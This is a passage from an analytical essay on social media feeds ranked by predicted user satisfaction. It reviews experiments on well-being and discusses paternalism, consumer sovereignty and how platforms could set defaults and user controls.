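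Few people would say they want more insults, so a satisfaction model could well learn to demote them. If this result is right, such a model could improve survey answers about posts while making users lonelier. People who had toxic posts hidden from them were no more likely than others to report that their experience of social media had changed, so a survey about the platform might have missed the harm too.

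There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The main analysis includes fewer than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled, although the treatment did not affect who dropped out. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.25 standard deviations, and small studies that find a significant effect tend to overstate it. Stray and colleagues tested a ranking that moved toxic posts down, using a related classifier on the same three platforms for much longer. Its estimated effect on well-being was 0.003 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.06. Both results could be right, because moving a toxic post down the feed is milder than removing it and the two studies asked different questions about mental health. But the larger study makes it less likely that reducing toxicity does serious harm in general.

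### Leaving the platform altogether

If changing a feed has small effects on users, experiments in which people stop using it might show how much it affects them overall. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports two large experiments run before the 2020 American election. Compared with a one-week break, a six-week break from Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and a six-week break from Instagram improved it by 0.041. In exploratory analysis, the Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25.

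A better ranking could improve mood by more than the 0.06 gained from leaving Facebook, because leaving removes the platform's benefits along with its harms. Suppose Facebook improves a person's mood by 0.10 through contact with friends and worsens it by 0.16 through everything else. Leaving would then improve mood by 0.06, while a ranking that halved the harm and kept all the benefit would improve it by 0.08. The experiments by Allcott and colleagues measure only the net effect, so they cannot show how much a better feed could improve mood.

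Telling people to use social media less seems to achieve little. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments with more than 870 young adults in which a daily limit of 30 or 60 minutes did not improve mental health. The vast majority of those given a limit exceeded it, so the experiments are better evidence about the effect of assigning a limit than about the effect of using the apps less.

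A deeper problem is that any study in which only a few people change their feeds or leave can miss benefits that would appear if everyone did. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) discusses this problem in connection with teenagers. A girl who quits for three weeks still has classmates who make their plans online and compare themselves with influencers. Her mood may barely change, even if the whole class would be better off without the apps. Tests of ranking changes have the same problem. If a satisfaction model leads creators to make better videos, people in the comparison group will see those videos too, and the test will understate the benefit.

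Felton recommends assigning whole groups, such as schools, to one condition or the other. A platform could assign cities or language communities. This requires a larger sample, because people in the same place resemble each other and so each adds less independent information. A standard formula multiplies the required sample by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of respondents in each group and ρ is the correlation between members of the same group. With 1,000 respondents per city and a correlation of just 0.01, a test that needed 6,400 respondents would need about 70,000.

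### A fuller test of a survey-trained ranking

The studies that measured people's lives did not test survey-trained rankings, and the companies that tested such rankings did not report on people's lives.

| Study | What changed | Ranking trained on users' survey answers? | Broadest outcome reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Engagement, chronological and simulated feeds | No, but the simulated feed used the answers directly | Reactions to each tweet |
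| Facebook, 2018 | Ranking by meaningful interactions | No | General well-being |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | No | General well-being |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Toxic posts hidden | No | Anxiety and depression |
| Allcott and colleagues | Accounts deactivated | No | Happiness, anxiety and depression |
| Meta's and Kuaishou's live tests | Satisfaction model added | Yes | Answers about videos, and use of the app |

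A company that already uses a satisfaction model could test whether it leaves users better off by switching it off for a random group of them for at least six months. A shorter test could mislead, because some of Facebook's and YouTube's changes to content quality had opposite effects on use in the short and long run. The company would recruit a paid panel before assigning users to groups. It would ask panel members about single videos, whole sessions and their lives, and at least one of the questions about videos would be one that the model was never trained on.

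A large platform can afford to run such a test. Stray and colleagues spent over $400,000, more than four fifths of it on recruiting participants, but a platform can invite its own users. The researchers offered $5 for each follow-up survey. At that price, one round of surveys would cost $64,000 for a test that can detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and $1.6 million for one that can detect 0.01.

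Even the cheaper test, with 6,400 respondents in each group, could rule out serious harm. Its margin of error is about 0.035 standard deviations, so if the estimated effect were zero, a loss of well-being larger than that would be unlikely. The harm in the Warwick experiment was more than four times that margin. The company should decide before the test how large a loss would make it withdraw the model.

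## Judging whether the objective is paternalistic

A ranking could leave users better off on all of these measures and still impose something they never agreed to. For example, a man taps on celebrity gossip every evening, but a satisfaction model predicts that he would rate it poorly, so the platform moves it down and shows him woodworking videos. He may be happier with them, but the platform has set aside what he chose in favour of what it thinks is good for him.

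Consumer sovereignty is the principle that people's own choices decide what counts as good for them. Paternalism means overriding or steering someone's choices for their own good without their consent. A company that picks a survey question because the answers predict return visits is steering people for its own benefit, which may be worse than paternalism but is a different fault. Demoting a video because it could get other people hurt isn't paternalistic either. If the man had switched on a setting to hide videos he would probably rate badly, the platform would have his consent to hide them.

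### Whose verdict counts

Defenders of satisfaction objectives can point out that users judge the content themselves. A broadcaster who schedules opera in the belief that it is good for people has ranked their pleasures for them. A satisfaction model starts with no such ranking, so if viewers report more satisfaction with wrestling than with opera, it ranks wrestling higher. A company that wants to overrule its users, as YouTube does with videos claiming that the moon landing was a hoax, can make that decision separately and openly.

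Ranking by engagement also steers people. One of some 500 posts has to come first, and a heavy weight on comments may well put an argument there. Even a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often. A company that dropped its surveys would still influence what people watch, but it would know less about whether they were glad to have watched it. This is only a partial defence of ranking by satisfaction, since users can still object to which posts it puts first.

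Kahneman and colleagues briefly discussed consumer sovereignty in their 1997 paper, using the example of an amnesic man who is indifferent between a working toaster and one that gives him shocks. They asked whether anyone should respect his indifference, and whether the preferences of ordinary people who ignore how long a pain lasted deserve more respect. They rejected one common argument against paternalism, that people generally know what is good for them, but they did not mean to support paternalism. They thought the value of freedom and the high risk that those with coercive power will abuse it made a sounder case against paternalism.

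Those two reasons don't apply equally to a feed. Moving gossip down the ranking doesn't coerce anyone, because the man can still search for it. But there is a real risk of abuse, because the company that decides what counts as satisfaction also earns money from the result.

### What the company still decides

Someone at the company chooses the survey question, when to show it, which answers count as favourable, how much they count against watch time, and whether to average over answers or over people. Any of these decisions can reverse a ranking. For example, the dull video about disputing a hospital bill ranks above the prank if users are asked about value, but below it if they are asked about their feelings. An engineer who prefers the hospital video can choose the question that favours it and cite the survey as justification, whereas a broadcaster who prefers opera has to defend that preference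 in public.

The user's verdict is also mostly a prediction. At Kuaishou, a model predicts the answers of the roughly 98 percent of people who ignore the survey question and of everyone who never sees it, based largely on what other people said. About two in five of the videos demoted under Meta's rule for its question about returning would have received a favourable answer from the viewer, so in those cases the platform went against the opinion it was supposed to follow.

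Such mistakes aren't paternalism, and engagement rankers make them too, but a person can correct an engagement ranker's mistakes more easily. Someone who watches 200 videos a day gives an engagement ranker 200 new pieces of evidence. At Kuaishou's rates, the same person answers a survey less than once every 50 days. If the model wrongly predicts that the man dislikes gossip, his taps on gossip may not correct the prediction, because the company built the model to depart from what taps suggest.

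Satisfaction objectives avoid the paternalism of a broadcaster whose experts decide which pleasures are better. They allow another kind, in which the company decides what to measure and whose answers stand in for everyone else's. The charge of paternalism is weakest when content is ranked lower because of a user's own answers and the user can easily reverse the change.

### Objections to experience as the standard

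Even a perfect record of how people feel would be the wrong guide if other things matter too. Some economists have nevertheless proposed judging public policies by experienced utility instead of preferences. Measuring experience avoids the errors people make when they predict their own enjoyment, because it records how life feels after they have adapted to new circumstances and turned their attention elsewhere.

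The main objection also comes from adaptation. Many people on dialysis report moods close to those of healthy people, yet would give up years of life for working kidneys. A government that went by mood alone would spend little on preventing kidney failure. The patients may only have lowered their standards for a good day, in which case a better scale would reveal the loss. But people can also mind being unable to travel during a week they would have happily spent at home. They care about having the option, which no measure of that week's mood would include.

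The philosopher Robert Nozick made a more general case in 1974 with the experience machine, an imaginary device that would give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in because we want to do these things, not just feel as if we were doing them. A hedonist can reply that people refuse for other reasons. They may fear that the machine will break, or they may be attached to the life they have. The same attachment might make someone who learned that their whole life had taken place in the machine prefer to stay in it.

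That reply weakens Nozick's example but not the simpler observation that people care about events they will never experience. Adler (2013), in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, distinguishes between using a survey to measure the quality of someone's mental states and using it to measure how far they have got what they want. The two can differ because people have preferences about the world outside their minds. A mother who reads a false report that her son has left a war zone feels better, but her wish for him to be safe is still unmet. Adler argues that surveys of well-being are poor evidence of whether people have got what they want.

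### Choosing what makes one less happy

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested whether people try to maximize their own happiness. They surveyed 2,699 people: patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a nationally representative telephone sample and Cornell students. They presented hypothetical decisions and asked respondents which option they would choose and which would give them greater well-being. One decision was between a job paying $80,000 a year with 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with unusual hours and about 6 hours of sleep.

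Choice and predicted well-being pointed to the same option 83 percent of the time. In the other 17 percent of cases, people chose the option they expected to be worse for them. Agreement ranged from well below 50 percent to above 95 percent, depending partly on the scenario and the wording. Part of the disagreement must come from careless answering. The researchers surveyed some respondents again weeks or months later to estimate how much, and their main results held up.

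The choices that departed from predicted well-being followed a pattern. When Benjamin and colleagues held predicted well-being constant, people favoured the option that promised more sense of purpose, more control over their lives, a happier family or higher social status. They also chose more money more often than they predicted it would make them happier. Choices matched predicted well-being least often in scenarios designed to resemble decisions the students considered important in their own lives. Still, predicted well-being explained choices better than any other single factor.

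Someone who takes the extra $60,000 and expects to be less happy may be making a mistake, or may want the money for their children's education. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* favours the second explanation, suggesting that scientists may have misread what people want, and adds that Kahneman later gave up on happiness. The choices were hypothetical and didn't involve videos. Fewer people may sacrifice happiness for a higher purpose when deciding whether to watch another clip.

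A question about satisfaction with life matched people's choices better than two questions about happiness did. If a platform wants to know what its users would choose on reflection, it should probably ask for an overall judgement, such as whether a video was worth their time, rather than whether it made them feel good. Such a question lets people take purpose and family into account. This would give the platform a better reply to Nozick, though it could no longer claim to measure experienced utility.

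### Judging welfare by choices alone

Some economists would defer to people's choices without considering their feelings. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) gives three possible reasons for deference: choices may be good evidence of well-being, a general policy of deference may lead to better government, or people's choices may deserve respect in themselves. The second reason applies well to a company with a billion users, because it holds even if the company is sometimes right about what those users would enjoy.

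The difficulty is that choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, deal with this by separating the options a person has from what they call ancillary conditions. These are features of the situation that can affect a choice but shouldn't matter to someone choosing on the person's behalf, such as which option is the default. They then define a cautious form of preference:

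x P* y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

Suppose a woman can watch a prank, a recipe or an interview. She watches the prank at eleven at night, when videos start automatically, but chooses the recipe when she picks the evening's viewing in the morning. Her choices conflict, so P* does not rank the prank against the recipe. But she never chooses the interview when either of the others is available, so both rank above it, and a platform could put the interview last without overruling her. Bernheim and Rangel proved that under weak assumptions such rankings never form a cycle. No other rule can rank more pairs of options without sometimes overruling a choice.

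When a user's late-night choice conflicts with the one they made that morning, someone has to decide which to disregard. One could disregard the late-night choice because autoplay exploits a lapse of self-control, or the morning choice because people planning their evening think too much about what they ought to like. Bernheim and Rangel say that one cannot tell from the choices alone which view is right. They would allow analysts to exclude choices made in situations that confuse or manipulate people, but ask for a justification each time.

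The judgment also depends on what counts as an ancillary condition. Autoplay is one because it affects how the woman chooses but wouldn't matter if someone else picked the video for her. Tiredness is harder to classify. It may weaken her self-control, but it may also make the prank more enjoyable, as hunger does for food. If it does, her late-night choice should count.

Survey answers carry little weight in this framework, because tapping "satisfied" is not a choice between videos. A question such as Facebook's, about which of two stories a person would rather see, comes closer, but it is at most a hypothetical choice in a different setting. The framework therefore does not justify demoting videos that a person picks in every situation, however badly they rate them. Turning on a setting that hides such videos would count, because that is a real choice.

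A defender of surveys can reply with an example from Bernheim's own paper. A person splits a sum of money equally with a partner to avoid feeling guilty, but would have been happier if someone else had given them the whole amount. No choice can reveal this, because choosing to let someone else be unfair would cause the same guilt. Applied to a feed, his model of guilt is:

well-being = enjoyment − (virtue of the most virtuous option − virtue of the option chosen)

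Suppose a gossip clip scores 8 for enjoyment and 3 for virtue, and a documentary scores 5 and 9. If both are on offer, guilt over the 6-point gap in virtue reduces the value of the gossip to 8 − 6 = 2, so the person picks the documentary, which gives 5. If only the gossip is on offer, the person feels no guilt and gets 8. The person would be better off with a feed that showed only gossip, but would never ask for one.

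Bernheim uses such cases to argue that economists can't reliably infer well-being from choices and should treat choices themselves as the standard. He thinks direct measures of well-being also have serious conceptual problems. The example gives a platform a reason to measure feelings, because settings and clicks both miss something. But a platform that acted on those measurements would be withholding documentaries from people who keep asking for them, which is fairly bold paternalism.

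### Opportunity instead of welfare

The economist Robert Sugden defends consumer sovereignty without assuming that people have consistent preferences. In *The opportunity criterion*, he starts from the moral value of opportunity and responsibility. In his view, people should be able to get whatever they might want, and they are responsible for how they use that opportunity. Sugden describes an economy in which rational traders compete to profit from dealing with consumers who are not rational, and shows that it satisfies this criterion in equilibrium.

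On a strict reading of this position, nobody should take the faulty toaster from the amnesic man without asking him, because that leaves him with fewer options, but putting a warning label on it would be fine. Most people would probably just remove the toaster. The example is extreme, but it shows that, on this reading, being sure that someone is making a mistake doesn't justify removing an option without asking them.

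*Taking psychology seriously*, a paper that assesses Sugden's later book, calls his approach a step in the right direction but argues that it takes too little from psychology. This criticism has some force for feeds. Few people will ever reach the 400th candidate, even though every video formally stays available however low it ranks, and a satisfaction objective therefore takes nothing away. A new ranking also usually makes some videos easier to find and others harder, so it doesn't give people more opportunity or less. The criterion therefore can't be used to judge whether the new ranking is an improvement, though it does favour offering both rankings.

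Sugden's result also relies on competition. If one shop won't sell people what they want, another can profit by doing so. A rival app could offer a Facebook user a different ranking, but it could not include the posts their friends make on Facebook. A dissatisfied user therefore has fewer alternatives than a shopper does.

### Content with too little

Choices and survey answers can both mislead if people have learned to want only what they can get. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. The standard example is Aesop's fox, who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. A person whose feed has only ever shown celebrity clips may watch them, enjoy them and rate them highly, never having seen the astronomy videos they would have loved.

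Anyone can use this objection to dismiss any preference they dislike. If the person says they are content, the critic can say that the feed has trained them to be. A platform could test whether the feed has shaped the person's taste by showing them a few astronomy videos over several weeks and seeing whether their choices and ratings change. If they still prefer the celebrities, there is little reason to call their taste adaptive. The test also steers the person mildly, but it adds options and is temporary.

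### Three users

The positions have different implications for three people. One keeps watching prank videos but rates them badly. Another follows a war closely and finds the coverage distressing, but wants to know what is happening. A third is happy with a feed full of false advice about curing back pain.

| Standard | Pranks | War news | False health advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced utility | Show fewer | Show less | Leave it, unless the advice later causes suffering |
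| Choices alone | Keep them, unless other choices conflict | Keep it | Set aside choices that rest on the false claim |
| Opportunity | Keep them, and offer a feed without them | Keep it | Keep it, and offer accurate advice too |
| Aims beyond experience | Find out why the person watches | Keep it | Correct it |

The prank watcher is the best case for a satisfaction objective. Their verdict is their own, they gave it after seeing the videos, and models of an impulsive user explain why they keep watching anyway. But they may instead be embarrassed to admit that they like pranks, or watch so that they have something to talk about with a teenage son. The platform could show a message such as "You've rated several prank videos badly. Show fewer?" A tap would give it an explicit instruction, so it wouldn't have to infer what the person wants. At the rate Kuaishou collects ratings, getting six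 from this person would take most of a year, so the platform might have to show the message after one or two.

The example of the news reader shows what goes wrong when a platform asks only about feelings. Kahneman and colleagues limited their theory to situations where a separate value judgement makes experience the relevant standard, so defenders of experienced utility could reply that the theory doesn't cover news. But then the company has to decide whether the standard applies to each kind of content, and it has to base that decision on something other than experience.

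It is harder to tell this reader apart from someone who also feels terrible and reads about the war until two in the morning, but wishes they could stop. Their clicks and moods are the same. Asking whether the time was well spent would distinguish them, as would offering to limit war coverage after midnight. This is the clearest example of a survey revealing something that neither behaviour nor a measure of pleasure could.

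No survey would reveal the third person's problem. They click on the false advice, enjoy it, and rate it as satisfying and worth their time. Judged by their experience, the feed does well until they put off seeing a doctor and the pain gets worse. Bernheim and Rangel's framework lets an analyst disregard choices people make while confused, but the analyst would still need to know what the person would choose if they knew the claim was false. If they would keep watching because the presenter is funny, the video should stay. Someone who agrees with Nozick would correct the advice anyway, since the person wants a healthy back and not just the belief that they are looking after it.

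A feed can also mislead by omission, as the one in the Twitter audit might have done when it followed readers' stated preferences and mostly dropped posts by their political opponents. In all such cases, a company that steps in for the user's own sake is being paternalistic, because it overrules everything the user has said and done. This may still be justified, and placing accurate advice beside the false video is a mild form of it. If the advice concerned an infectious disease, the company could also appeal to the safety of other people. But it can't honestly present the decision as its users' own.

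### Letting people choose the objective

Getting users' consent would answer much of the charge of paternalism. A platform could let users choose whether their feed is ranked by what they tend to watch, what they tend to rate well, or a mixture. They would then control the weight given to satisfaction, which has the most direct effect on the feed. Users could also choose the survey question, so that one person's feed is ranked for entertainment and another's for being informed. This takes more work, because each question needs its own satisfaction model. A platform that collects 90,000 answers a week would get only 30,000 per question if it asked three questions instead of one, unless it interrupted people more often.

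People may pick the setting they think they ought to want, as in the example of guilt. To help with this, the platform could give someone a week of each ranking, in random order and without labels, and then ask which one to keep. Their choice would have consequences, and they would know what both options are like. Those who judge welfare by people's choices would accept the result as evidence, and those who judge it by experience mostly would too. But the second group would add that people choose between two weeks by how they remember them, and memory tends to neglect how long things lasted.

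Ticking a box when opening an account is weak consent. A new user can't know what a satisfaction objective will do to their feed, and the company may later change the survey question or double the objective's weight. It would make more sense to ask for consent after people have seen the effect, and again after a large change.

An easy way to leave the ranking matters for the same reason. Switching to another ranking should take one tap, and the app should remember the choice. Cunningham and colleagues cite 2022 research on Twitter, which found that 1 to 10 percent of users had opted out of the algorithmic feed. Deleting the account is a poor substitute, because the person loses their friends' posts along with the ranking.

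Companies could also publish the objective, including the wording of the question, when it appears, which answers count as favourable and how much they affect the feed. Creators can already see the question in the app, though companies might still worry that they would exploit the published details. The workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe found no strong evidence about how transparency affects retention. One platform found that people returned more often when it told them which of their contacts had clicked on an item, but that kind of explanation doesn't reveal what the ranking is designed to achieve.

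### The power of the default

Remedies that depend on settings will not reach most people, because so few users use any ranking control. Internal Meta documents from 2022 report that young users rarely change their settings, and that some found it overwhelming to try to change their notifications. The company's default ranking will therefore determine what nearly everyone sees.

According to Meta's figures on hidden like counts, almost nobody hid the counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 65 percent of people turned it off when hiding was the default. If the two groups were otherwise similar, roughly 34 percent of people would have accepted either default, and most of the rest cared enough to change the setting. Low use of a control may therefore mean that people are content with the default.

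It may also mean that they haven't noticed. People can easily see that a like count is missing and know what to do about it, but they can't see the gossip that a satisfaction model ranked 300th. They are least able to undo a default when they can't tell what it has removed, as is usually the case with a ranking.

Better design can get more people to use controls. Platforms have introduced controls at sign-up, prompted people at certain points in a session and put a control on every item. One platform increased participation up to tenfold with such methods, but if only 2 percent of users had used a control before, 80 percent still never would have. Some people at the workshop hoped that users could one day tell an AI assistant in plain language what they wanted to see. Others doubted that people who don't use simple controls would write out their preferences.

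The company has to set a default, and it should base that decision on something better than its own preference. It could run the two-week trial with a random sample of users and require each of them to choose a ranking at the end. The sample would be more representative of all users than the few who seek out a settings page. If 60 percent chose the satisfaction ranking, it would be a reasonable default, although it would be wrong for the other 40 percent unless they switched.

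The company could suit more users by setting different defaults for different groups. Suppose half of users come mainly for entertainment and half mainly for news, and 85 percent of the entertainment group and 35 percent of the news group chose the satisfaction ranking. Making that ranking the default for everyone would suit 60 percent of users. Giving each group the ranking that most of its members chose would suit 75 percent.

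That leaves a quarter of users with the wrong ranking, and the platform should try to identify them instead of waiting for them to find the settings. A person who repeatedly searches for something the ranking has moved down is disagreeing with the ranking. After the man's third search for celebrity gossip in a week, the app could tell him that it has been showing him less gossip because it predicted he would rate it badly, and ask whether he wants to see more.
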